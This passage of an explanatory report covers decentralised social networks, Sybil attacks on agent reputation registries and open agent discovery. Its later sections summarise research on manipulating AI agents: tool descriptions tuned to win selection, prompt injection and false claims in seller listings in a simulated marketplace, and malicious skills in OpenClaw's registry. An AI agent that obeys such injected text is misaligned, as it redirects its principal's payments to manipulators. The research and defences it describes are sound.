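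Threads, which Meta launched in 2023, grew over the same period. Similarweb's figures in The Desk show that its daily users rose 21.3% in a year, to about 49 times Bluesky's 3 million. People join Threads with the Instagram account they already have. Threads users can share their posts with the Fediverse if they turn that on, so the largest of the three networks supports an open protocol, although hardly any of them need to know about it.

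### Who holds the accounts

Mastodon's concentration is an old concern. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (Raman, Joglekar et al., 2019) measured the network and found "natural pressures towards recentralisation". One pressure is that newcomers have to choose a server before they know how servers differ. In 2023 Mastodon's official app began suggesting the project's own server, mastodon.social, to everyone who signed up, which made joining easier but added users to what was already the largest server.

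Bluesky is far more concentrated than the fediverse. In mid-November 2026 the seven largest independent hosts in bskycheck's list together had about 256,000 accounts, or 0.5% of the total. The largest, Bridgy Fed, mostly mirrors accounts from Mastodon, and without it the share is 0.3%. Are We Decentralized Yet, a site that tracks both networks, measures concentration with the same index that Sohail applied to MCP servers. A monopoly scores 1 on this index, and the Bluesky network scores about 0.99 if the company hosts all the other accounts. A network in which one server had half the accounts and thousands of small ones shared the rest would score about 0.25.

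The independent hosts' share is a little higher if we count only active accounts. About 22,400 accounts on those seven hosts were active on 15 November, equal to about 1.6% of the number active across the network on a day in early December. New users are also more likely to choose an independent host. In the last week of October, bskycheck counted 2,400 sign-ups on independent hosts and 141,508 on Bluesky's own, which gave independent hosts 1.7% of the total. Two weeks later their share was 3.1%, although a third of their sign-ups were Mastodon accounts arriving through Bridgy Fed.

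Some users want independence from Bluesky's default host, but they are a small group and tend to be more committed than most. On 15 November, 24% of the accounts at Eurosky, a European non-profit host, were active, compared with about 3% of all Bluesky accounts on a normal day. Eurosky promises users that their accounts won't be at the mercy of "arbitrary or capricious corporate and government decisions".

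### Is Bluesky decentralized?

Christine Lemmer-Webber, who co-wrote ActivityPub, argued during the post-election surge that Bluesky was neither decentralized nor federated (*How decentralized is Bluesky really?*, 2024). She compared ActivityPub to sending letters to people's houses, and Bluesky to everyone leaving their letters at one post office, where anyone looking for replies has to sort through the whole pile. This design, which she called a shared heap, gives everyone a complete view of each conversation, but only if somebody stores and searches everything. The storage a relay needed grew from 1 terabyte in July 2024 to about 5 in November. She argued that small organisations could run a data server, but that the relay and the App View would probably always need a large company.

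In a follow-up, *Re: Re: Bluesky and Decentralization* (2024), she worked out what would happen if every user ran a full copy. If 26 users each send one message a day to one person, ActivityPub makes 26 deliveries. A shared heap needs 676, because each user has to receive all 26 messages. Five more users add 5 deliveries with ActivityPub and 285 with a shared heap. In general, n self-hosted users need about n deliveries with addressed messages and n² with a shared heap.

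Bryan Newbold, an engineer at Bluesky, had replied on bnewbold.net within a week of Lemmer-Webber's first essay. He conceded that almost everyone was on the company's servers, that private messages ran entirely through the company, and that a full relay by then needed some 16 terabytes. But he argued that people expect complete threads and instant notifications, and that any successful public network eventually gets a large index, as the web got Google. He thought it better to plan for one and give every competitor the same data. He judged the network by whether someone else could replace each part of it, which the company calls "credible exit". Lemmer-Webber agreed that this was a worthwhile goal, though not the same as decentralization.

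Part of the dispute was over how to define decentralization. Newbold used the definition in Nottingham's RFC 9518, under which a network is decentralized if "complete reliance upon a single point is not always required". Lemmer-Webber traced the phrase to a 1964 paper by Paul Baran, who used it to describe a hierarchical network he thought was still too centralized. She also compared choosing between a few giant providers to having only Burger King and McDonald's in town. She is right about the history, and the definition is so weak that almost any network with a backup would meet it.

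Events have supported Newbold's view on replaceability. Some months later, *Bluesky Report*, a newsletter, found that several public relays and App Views were running and that the first people were using Bluesky without any of the company's infrastructure. The n² argument is also weaker than it looks, because the network doesn't need a full copy for each person. If ten organisations each index the whole network, each post goes to ten places, however many users there are. Indexing everything costs too much for individuals, but not for universities or large non-profits. Lemmer-Webber's description of power still fits, because only about 1% of people have used the available ways to leave.

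The sharpest disagreement was about whether users could leave Bluesky in a crisis. The company holds the cryptographic keys of most accounts, so users have to trust it to carry out the move. Newbold answered that a user who has moved can replace all the old keys, and that after a 72-hour recovery period the company has no control over the account. Both points are correct, so it is safe to leave while on good terms with the company but risky to wait for a conflict. The company also ran the directory that lists where each account is, although outsiders kept copies and would notice if it altered old entries.

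### Blocking a whole server

Fediverse servers have no common authority. Each administrator sets the rules for their own server and can block all contact with another, which is called defederation. They can't change the other server's rules or shut it down. When Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, adopted Mastodon's software in 2019, many servers blocked it, but Gab kept operating for its own users.

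Beehaw lost more by blocking other servers. It runs Lemmy, Fediverse software for discussion forums, and hosted some of the busiest Lemmy forums. In June 2023, as people were leaving Reddit in large numbers, it blocked lemmy.world and sh.itjust.works, two of the largest Lemmy servers. Both let anyone join immediately, while Beehaw asked applicants to explain why they wanted to join. Beehaw's few volunteers couldn't keep up with the trouble from the two servers, and the software gave them no more selective tool. The block worked, but it also shut thousands of well-behaved people out of Beehaw's forums and cut Beehaw's own members off from two of the most active servers on the network.

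When an administrator blocks a whole server because 20 of its 20,000 users cause trouble, the other 19,980 are cut off too. Blocks between a large server and a small one do more harm to the small server's users, who lose contact with far more people. An administrator who depends on the goodwill of mastodon.social's administrators therefore has less freedom than the protocol allows in principle, much like a small email provider that depends on Gmail.

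Bluesky governs by default settings instead. Its own labeler applies to every user who signs up, and anyone can run another, but users have to find it and subscribe. When Singh and colleagues tested the default labeler, their annotators agreed with 83.7% of a sample of its labels, but found 4.5 times as much harmful content in 1,000 random posts as it had. In some countries the company also applies labels at the authorities' request, and users there can't turn them off. Turkey's labeler had hidden 25 accounts and 6 posts. Users can avoid those labels by switching to another organisation's app that doesn't apply them, but only if they know that other apps exist.

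### From social networks to agents

There is reason to expect agents to go the same way. Bluesky users could switch hosts for free without losing their friends, but about 99 in 100 stayed with the default. They chose Bluesky because it felt like Twitter, and many more people chose Threads because they already had an account. An assistant that comes with the phone has the same advantage. Most people won't compare registries of service agents, just as they don't compare data servers.

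The main objection is that an agent could do the work of moving an account. It could read the terms of twelve hosts, copy the data, update the directory and check that nothing is missing, and the user would only have to approve. This would help people who want to move but never do. But moving a Bluesky account is already free, and most users have never thought about which host theirs is on. The agent would also have to suggest the move, and one from Meta is unlikely to recommend leaving Meta.

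Firms have a stronger reason to care, because dependence costs them money. Suppose a guesthouse takes €40,000 a year in bookings through a platform that charges 15%, and its other costs take half of that revenue. It earns €14,000. If it leaves the platform and runs its own agent for €500 a year, it is better off if it loses less than 27.5% of its bookings. If another agent did all the setup for free, that limit would rise only to 30%. The effort of setup therefore matters much less to the guesthouse than whether guests' assistants would still find it.

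It can also do both. Each direct booking saves the 15% fee, so its own agent pays for itself once a twelfth of bookings are direct. Many firms will probably own the domain and let a large company run the agent, as they do with email. They would then have a portable identity, but there would not be many independent operators. Bluesky's key problem suggests that firms should secure their own address before they have a dispute with a host.

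The two designs also suit different parts of an agent network. A booking concerns two parties, so it can be sent as an addressed message, and the computing needed to serve one guesthouse doesn't grow with the network. Finding the guesthouse requires an index of everything on offer, which is closer to Bluesky's shared heap. A public stream of listings would let several directories compete using the same data, though Bluesky's experience suggests that most people would still use the first directory.

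Eurosky could cheaply test whether effort is what keeps Bluesky users from moving. It could offer a random half of interested users an agent that carries out the whole move and give the other half written instructions. If many more people moved with the agent's help, effort was the obstacle, but if hardly anyone in either group moved, they didn't want to. For firms, the best test will come when Meta starts to charge its planned fee on sales through Muse. If firms want independence, more of them should then put an agent on their own domain, and a growing share of their sales should come through it. Sales are a better measure than the number of agents, since a firm can publish an agent card and then neglect it, as most people have done with their Bluesky accounts.

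## Fake identities and reputation in networks anyone can join

The number of agents on a network can also be misleading, because one person can create as many as they like. Suppose an assistant looking for a guesthouse in Porto finds one with 400 good reviews, each from a different agent. If the owner runs all 400 agents, the reviews are worthless, but the assistant sees only the agents' names and can't tell that one person runs them all.

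In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities to gain influence in a system that counts identities. A company that runs a platform can make such attacks expensive by asking each user for a phone number or a bank card. An open network has no operator responsible for these checks.

### Why an open network can't count its members

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur proved that a network without a trusted authority can't ensure that different identities belong to different parties, except under assumptions that no large network meets. Members of such a network can only test strangers themselves or rely on other members to vouch for them.

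A test for fake identities has to require something one party couldn't do for two identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. But if a phone has to be able to solve the puzzle, a data centre can solve many at once. An attacker with 500 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 500 members. The network would also have to test everyone at the same moment. If it tests newcomers as they arrive, an attacker can solve one puzzle, collect an identity, and repeat this indefinitely with the same computer.

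Vouching has a similar weakness. If a network accepts anyone whom ten members vouch for, an attacker who gets ten identities in can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak computer can get extra identities accepted if members run their tests at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present one identity to the first ten, another to the next ten and so on, until 100 identities each have ten honest vouchers.

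Websites often use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Traupman mentions them as a way to stop automated sign-ups, but a network for agents can't use them because its honest members are software too.

Some systems that seem to need no authority implicitly rely on one. Douceur's examples include storage systems that identify computers by their internet addresses or domain names, which depend on ICANN, the body that coordinates both. An A2A agent card on a company's own domain also depends on ICANN. But one customer can buy a thousand domain names, so requiring a domain only adds a cost to each identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls certification by a trusted authority the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but notes that Douceur doesn't explain how the authority would ensure that each party gets only one certificate.

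### The cost of letting people start again

If new identities are free, a cheat can use one at a time and replace it after cheating. *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a group whose members meet in random pairs each round. Each member of a pair gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up what a name has done before, but a cheat who returns under a new name looks the same as a newcomer.

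If members treat newcomers well, a member can gain by cheating, changing names and cheating again. In Friedman and Resnick's model, established members prevent this by cheating newcomers some of the time. Newcomers put up with it, and a cheat who changes names has to go through it again. Honest newcomers are cheated too. If a tenth of the members leave and are replaced each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95, and if a fifth are replaced, it falls to about 0.89. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where a few members make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble.

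In a real market, a newcomer's dues may be a low price, a small first order or a delay. Friedman and Resnick give the example of eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. A new guesthouse might have to let its first guests pay when they leave.

A long record also reveals less about an agent than about a person. Older reputation methods assume fairly stable identities, but an owner can replace an agent's code and keep its name, as Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*. The owner may also be able to sell the name, along with its good reviews.

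### What happened in an open registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep together. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or operator can review it. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and review on all three blockchains up to 13 May.

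The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number, which its owner can sell, and a link to a file that describes the agent. The reputation registry stores reviews, each with a score and labels that the reviewer chooses. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of agents' work, but the researchers found no working version of it on these blockchains.

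| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
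| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Cost of 1,000 reviews at that price | $55 | $4.20 | $2.70 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file that listed at least one service address. The count includes agents whether or not they answer at those addresses. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the agents. The same description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain.

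At least 98.7% of the reviews on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents usually accept to any agent.

The registry's own summary of an agent's reputation is a plain average of review scores, which can be almost any size. The agent with the most reviews had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average by adding perfect scores. An agent with n reviews averaging m needs n(t − m)/(100 − t) perfect scores to reach an average of t, so one with ten reviews averaging 80 needs ten to reach 90. Most agents have so few reviews that the median agent needs only one perfect score.

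The prices in the table cover only the reviews. An attacker who wants each review to come from a different account also has to set up and fund 1,000 accounts, which costs a little more. There isn't much to steal yet. Among agents on Base that had received any traceable payments, the median had taken in $0.70, which is still 259 times the cost of a false review.

The standard includes a warning that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and it leaves other services to determine which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that the system for rating reviewers that the standard depends on didn't exist yet. The ban on reviewing one's own agent does little, because an owner can review the agent from a new account.

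### How reliable the Sybil figures are

A new blockchain account needs currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it its first coins. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first coins back through earlier accounts and flagged reviewers whose coins came from the same original source.

This method can flag honest people. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay out to thousands of customers from one account, and two strangers who bought their first coins there would seem linked. The method excludes smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, as sources, but exchanges often pay from ordinary accounts. A company that sets up and funds accounts for its customers would also look like an attacker.

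The method can also miss attackers, such as those who fund each account from a different source or through a smart contract. In one case on Base, a single operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more. The study doesn't give an error rate, so its percentages are best read as the share of reviewers under suspicion.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that most of these reviewers were independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews, about three quarters of the total, and nearly three quarters of those reviews gave a score of exactly 70. These reviews look automated, but they could come from a clumsy rating service rather than a fraud. For agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered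 it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, the opposite of what sellers buying praise would want.

On Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, agents far outnumbered their owners. The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found in its exposed database that they belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. A few people may have owned most of them. Owning many agents isn't dishonest, but in a vote among Moltbook's agents, an owner would have had one vote for each agent they owned.

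### Trust that starts from the buyer

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed in 2005 that some reputation rules resist false identities better than others. Traupman explains that every symmetric rule is vulnerable. A rule is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on which members gave them. An attacker can use false agents to copy the whole network, including its ratings, and put its own agent in the place of the best-rated seller. A symmetric rule must then give that agent the same score as the original seller.

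Reputation rules that start from a particular member's point of view can better resist Sybil attacks, and Stannat, Ileri and colleagues credit Cheng and Friedman with proving that some of these rules do resist them. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) see a trade-off between resisting Sybil attacks, needing no trusted party and working for many purposes.

To see why the starting point matters, suppose the researcher travelling to Lisbon and Porto has an assistant that trusts a conference organiser up to 50 and a Lisbon hotel up to 30, because it has dealt with both. The organiser trusts one of an attacker's agents up to 3, and the hotel trusts another up to 2. The assistant pays a stranger only if chains of trust lead to that stranger and every link has enough unused trust to cover the payment.

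The attacker now adds 10,000 false agents that trust each other up to a million. Every chain from the assistant to them still crosses the link worth 3 or the link worth 2, so together they can get at most 5 from her. If the assistant instead allowed 5 to every agent with good reviews, the same agents could get 50,000.

The protection depends on how careful her contacts are. If the organiser raises its trust in the attacker's agent from 3 to 300, the most she can lose rises to 52, which is the 50 she trusts the organiser with plus the 2 through the hotel.

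### Testing trust links on payments

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this rule to payments between agents. A program on a blockchain checks that a payment's route has enough room and reserves it, so two payments can't both rely on the same 5 units. If the buyer is satisfied, the room becomes free again and her direct trust in the seller grows by the size of the payment. If she complains, every link on the route permanently loses that amount.

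When the researchers added 10,000 false identities, the amount that honest buyers could lose at any one time didn't change. Losses can still add up over time, however. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the feedback deadline, the amount taken stops counting toward the limit, and the attacker can take another 5. An attacker can also serve buyers honestly until they trust it more, and then cheat them.

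Honest payments can fail too, because there may be no route with enough capacity. The researchers tried 100 payments on a network of 1,055 members built from real Ethereum transactions. At most 50 went through, and for 44 of the 100, no route could have carried the full amount. Nearly all payments succeeded on larger artificial networks with many more links per member. A new web of agents would be more like the first network, so the method would work worst early on, when attracting members matters most.

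In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use buyers' past payments instead of asking members to declare whom they trust. Their data cover 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services. The median payment was one cent. The researchers work for Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments.

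Suppose a buyer has paid a translation service $4. A second customer has paid $8 each to the translation service and a map service, and a third has paid $1 to each. In one version of Anduin, the second and third customers each add to the map service's score for the buyer. Each adds the smallest payment on the chain that runs from the buyer to the translation service, then to that customer, then to the map service. The second customer adds 4, the third adds 1, and the score is 5. In the version that performed best, a customer can also use what another leaves unused of the limit set by the buyer's $4 payment. The third leaves 3 unused, so the second adds 7, and the score is 8.

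An attacker who runs the map service can create fake customers, but they count only after paying the translation service real money. Payments between the attacker's own accounts cost only the fees and don't raise its score by themselves. Xiong and colleagues' suggestion that every review should refer to a real payment is weaker because an attacker can pay its own agent and keep the money. Under Anduin, the attacker's score can't exceed what it has paid to honest sellers, provided that no honest customer has paid the attacker and the attacker doesn't control a seller the buyer already uses.

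The researchers tested 813 buyers who had together spent $41,331.

| | Recommendations from similar customers | Anduin's best version |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the seller that the buyer chose next in first place | 23.2% of buyers | 22.8% of buyers |
| Cost of first place on all 813 lists | $358 | $8,259 |
| Cost of a place in the top 25 on all lists | $50 | $554 |
| Cost of first place for the largest buyer | $1.86 | $291 |

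Anduin therefore makes first place 23 times as expensive with hardly any loss of accuracy. But the new price of $8,259 is only about $10 per buyer, and less than the $12,612 the largest buyer had spent. An attacker could get into the top five on every list for $1,661, which may be enough if assistants compare several sellers before they choose.

The test also left out most buyers. Of 136,646 buyers, 3,656 paid anyone in the month after the ranking, and 813 of those tried an established seller that was new to them. Anduin can't rank anything for a buyer with no payment history. Its results for one-cent purchases may not hold for hotel rooms, because it can be worth spending far more on a false reputation to steal one large payment.

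### What a new honest seller pays

Both systems impose the kind of dues on newcomers that Friedman and Resnick describe. Under Anduin, the guesthouse in Porto has no score for a buyer until it is paid by someone who has bought from one of the same sellers as that buyer. In the test, a seller needed at least two paying customers to appear on any list. The guesthouse therefore has to find its first guests elsewhere, perhaps through friends or a directory whose operator checks each entry.

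AgentValve lets a new seller buy its first trust. It relies on members called TrustRoots, which it assumes are honest. If the guesthouse pays a non-refundable fee of 90, a TrustRoot extends it 90 in trust, enough for one payment of 90. When the first guest pays, the 90 in trust stays reserved until she gives feedback or the deadline passes. If she is satisfied, that trust becomes available again and she trusts the guesthouse directly up to 90, so people who trust her can book through her.

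This suits a seller that delivers within seconds. But a guesthouse may take payment in June for a stay in September, and to hold ten prepaid bookings of 90 before it has built up any other trust, it needs 900 in fees. A shorter feedback deadline would let it take more prepaid bookings sooner, but the deadline would pass before a guest could arrive and discover that the guesthouse didn't exist. The guesthouse could avoid the problem by taking payment on arrival.

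The fee can't be much lower, because cheats pay it too. If a fee of 90 bought 900 in trust, an attacker could pay it, take 900 from buyers and start again under another name. If the fee equals the trust it buys, a cheat who is caught the first time only breaks even.

### Fees, stakes and credentials

Other defences put a price on each identity or have someone check it.

| Method | What 1,000 false identities need | What an honest newcomer needs | Who has to be trusted |
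|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee of 10 | 10,000 in fees | 10 | Nobody, if the software collects the fee automatically |
| Stake of 100 | 100,000 in deposits, at risk only if caught | 100 to lock up | Whoever judges misconduct |
| Verified organisations | 1,000 registered companies | A registered company | Company registers and the firms that check them |
| Personhood credentials | 1,000 people who lend or sell theirs | One enrolment | The issuer |

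An entry fee is the only one of these that can work without an issuer or a judge, but it affects rich and poor members differently. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, money matters a hundred times as much to poor members as to wealthy ones, so a fee high enough to stop wealthy cheats also keeps out honest poor people. A stake is a deposit that honest members get back, so it costs them less than a fee in the end, but somebody has to decide who loses it. Friedman and Resnick consider this a disadvantage because the decision requires a central authority.

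Verifying organisations means relying on identity issuers again, though not necessarily a single one. Each country has its own company register, and a network could accept all of them. This would work well for airlines and hotels, but it would exclude a hobbyist who offers a useful agent. One person could also still hold many identities by owning many companies.

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who hasn't already received one, without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick described a forerunner, the once-in-a-lifetime identifier, using the example of an envelope and carbon paper. A member writes a new name on a sheet, puts it in an envelope with the carbon paper and signs the outside. The issuer checks the signature against its list of people who have already had a name and, if the member isn't on it, signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon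 paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet, so the member can prove that the issuer approved the name, but the issuer doesn't know what the name is. Cryptography can do the same with digital keys.

They wrote that the issuer "will be a monopolist", since competing issuers would have to share their lists to stop people from getting a name from each. They suggest auctioning the position, fixing the price in the contract and auditing the issuer regularly. A network could also tolerate some duplication. If it accepts five issuers that don't share lists, nobody depends on a single issuer, and one person can get only five names, far fewer than 10,000.

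For agents, the owner would hold the credential. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per account, and a credential would let a network count one owner's 88 agents as a single reviewer. As Ramji and colleagues point out, the credential can't show whether any of the 88 is good at its job. Owners might also rent out their credentials. If each rental cost $5, 1,000 false reviews would cost $5,000 instead of the $2.70 they cost on Base. The attack would still be possible, but it would no longer be worth the cost to a seller that takes in 70 cents.

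## Spam, impersonation and ranking manipulation in agent discovery

Before an assistant can check the reputation of a guesthouse in Porto, it needs a list of guesthouses, and whoever supplies that list strongly influences which one gets the booking. If anyone can add a listing, the supplier also has to deal with people who add junk listings, impersonate others or write whatever will get them chosen.

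### Five ways to find an agent

An assistant can find other agents through known addresses, registries, description files such as A2A's agent cards, a search service that has collected many descriptions, or a platform's own catalogue. Who controls the listings depends on the method.

| Method | Who may list | Who ranks | Who can remove a listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known address | Anyone who runs an agent | Nobody | The agent's owner or its hosting company |
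| Description file | Anyone with a domain | Nobody | The domain's owner or its hosting company |
| Registry | Anyone who meets the operator's rules | The operator, if it ranks at all | The operator |
| Search service | Anyone whose description the service chooses to collect | The service | The service, from its own results only |
| Platform's catalogue | Businesses that the platform approves | The platform | The platform, which can usually cut off the agent too |

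Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) combines description files with search services. Bu, Courtney and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, a draft by engineers at Google, GoDaddy, Microsoft and Hugging Face, set out a process that would work like this for the guesthouse:

1. The guesthouse puts a file called ai-catalog.json at a fixed address on its domain. Each entry has a name, a type, an identifier that contains the domain, and either the agent's full description or a link to it. The owner can add two to five sample requests, such as "find a quiet room near Porto's main station".
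2. Search services, which ARD calls registries, crawl the web for these files. The owner can help them with a line in robots.txt, a tag on a web page or a record in the domain name system.
3. An assistant sends a registry a request in ordinary language, with filters if it needs them.
4. The registry returns matching entries, each with a relevance score from 0 to 100. It can also query other registries and merge their results, or name some for the assistant to try.
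5. The assistant picks an entry and connects through A2A, MCP or whatever else the agent uses.

The current *ARD Specification* has changed the format of the entries but keeps the search and the links between registries.

Anyone can publish a file without permission, but each registry decides what to index and how to rank it. The *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* acknowledges the result in its introduction: "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set." A registry that drops the guesthouse can't take down its file, but assistants that use only that registry will no longer find it.

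Few businesses publish these files yet. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) reports that a check of 37,751 reachable domains at the end of July, nine weeks after the v0.9 draft, found nine publishers. Only two of the eleven organisations on the project's list of contributors had a file on any of their domains. Google may increase adoption through Lighthouse, its tool for checking websites. *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery* (Southern, 2026) reports that Lighthouse now includes an ARD check, which is also due to appear in Chrome's developer tools.

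### Spam and impersonation

People can abuse an open listing system in three ways. Spam is a flood of worthless listings. Impersonation is posing as a known business. Ranking manipulation is using text or activity to make an agent choose a listing it otherwise wouldn't.

Spamming takes no skill, because adding another entry to a file is free. Suppose 20 real guesthouses in Porto have listings and a spammer adds 980 that lead nowhere. An assistant that picks ten listings at random will find at least one real guesthouse only about one time in five. The registry therefore has to filter or rank listings, and ARD's sample requests make that harder than necessary. Registries may use them to match entries to searches, so publishers can suggest when their own entries should appear. Web pages once listed their own keywords in a similar way, and so many sites stuffed the list with popular words that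 Google stopped using it for ranking.

ARD does better against impersonation. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* requires a registry to check that a file sits on the domain it claims or is cryptographically linked to that domain. A file on untrusted.com can't pass as Google's. But the check shows only who controls the domain, so a fraudster can register a name one letter away from the guesthouse's and pass. Unless an assistant has booked with the guesthouse before, it has no known name to compare with the fake one.

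The check also reveals little about people who publish under someone else's domain. In one of the draft's examples, a hobbyist's weather agent has an identifier under Hugging Face's domain because she hosts it there. The domain identifies only the host, so the assistant has to rely on Hugging Face for any information about her.

ARD deliberately leaves safety to others. Its relevance score must not count as a rating of trust or safety, so a fraudulent listing can score 100 if it perfectly matches "find a room in Porto". API Evangelist calls this rule the most disciplined line in the specification. The rule is sensible, but an assistant's maker could easily break it by sending every request to the top result.

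### How a listing influences the model that reads it

An ordinary search engine scores how well a description matches a request. The description can raise the score, but it can't change the engine's task. A language model, however, receives its principal's instructions and the seller's description as one sequence of text. Developers train models to prioritize the principal's words, but nothing in the design strictly separates the two.

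Sellers can exploit this through persuasion or prompt injection. Persuasion uses claims that might also sway a person, such as an award or thousands of happy customers. Prompt injection disguises part of the description as an instruction to the model. Injection is easier to filter because an honest guesthouse has no reason to include instructions for its customers' assistants, whereas some persuasive claims are true, and an assistant that ignored every award would lose useful information. ARD lets an entry link to certificates that an assistant or registry can check, which helps with formal audits but not with subjective claims such as "the best breakfast in Porto".

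The wording of a tool's description can strongly affect how often agents choose it, even without false claims or prompt injection. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues let models choose between competing tools and edited only the descriptions. With the most effective edits, GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B used a tool more than ten times as often as tools with their original descriptions. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automated the editing and raised a tool's selection rate from around 20%, which is what five equal tools would each get by chance, to as much as 81%. Text tuned on one model often worked on others, but paraphrasing the descriptions reduced the effect. A registry could paraphrase every entry, though it would then be writing the promotional text for the tools it lists.

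### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), nearly all at Microsoft, tested whole purchases in a market where everything is invented. Assistant agents search for businesses, talk to the businesses' service agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version of the market has 300 businesses and 100 customers, who want either a Mexican meal or a contractor. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

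A customer gains only if the purchase includes every item and feature she asked for. Her gain is then twice the average price of the items, less what she pays. If a meal costs 10 on average, she gains 11 by paying 9 at a restaurant with the outdoor seating she wanted, but loses 8 by paying 8 at one without it. The assistant can learn about seating only by asking, so the test rewards good questions as well as low prices.

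When the search gave assistants the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and worse still with longer lists. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Spam could therefore hurt customers just by lengthening the list, even if every spam listing were harmless.

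For the manipulation test, some businesses put false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors or one of two strengths of prompt injection in their descriptions. The results varied widely between models:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of them.
- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, but strong injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market.
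- GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable. Injection often sent all their payments to the manipulator, and false credentials and popularity also worked well on the two open models.

Newer models were not always harder to manipulate. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest of the leading models and the most resistant, but GPT-OSS-20B came out after GPT-4.1 and did much worse, so size and training seem to matter as much as release date. The test included none of the models that lead in late 2026, which may well resist these descriptions. But the manipulators in the test used fixed text, while a real seller could keep rewriting a listing until it worked, as *ToolTweak* does. Many assistants may also use a small model to make the first selection, because small models remain cheap.

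Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, a bias unrelated to deception and the strongest in the study. A guesthouse might therefore gain more by replying faster than by improving its rooms. Models chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, and in many cases almost never chose the third. The 60% was for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, the least biased case, where it chose the third offer 13.3% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, which resisted every manipulation attempt, took the first offer every time in some conditions.

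An assistant's maker could probably fix much of this without a better model, by having its software collect offers for ten seconds and show them to the model together, in random order. In a separate test with three identical businesses, the leading models chose almost evenly between positions on a list of search results, so the problem seems to come from when an offer arrives. Bansal and colleagues didn't test such a fix, and it wouldn't help businesses that the search leaves out.

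### The malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that runs on its user's computer. Users can extend it with skills (packages of instructions, often with code) from a public registry called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills there.

In February 2026 Koi Security examined the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported that 341 (12%) were malicious. It traced 335 of these to a single campaign. Many posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency tools, and told users to first install another program, which stole passwords and other data. Some had misspellings of "ClawHub" as their names. The campaign combined spam with impersonation, and requiring publishers to have a week-old account did not stop it.

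Another security company, Snyk, scanned 3,984 skills that month, confirmed 76 (about 2%) as malicious, and found at least one critical security problem in 13.4%. The two companies used different methods, so the gap between 2% and 12% doesn't show that the registry improved.

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, first added a button for reporting skills, and the registry hid any skill that more than three users had reported. This is quick, but someone with four accounts could hide a competitor's skill. OpenClaw then began sending every skill to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. The registry blocks skills that the scan finds malicious, adds warnings to suspicious ones and repeats the scans daily. OpenClaw warned that a well-hidden prompt injection could still get through, since it may consist of ordinary sentences with no harmful code.

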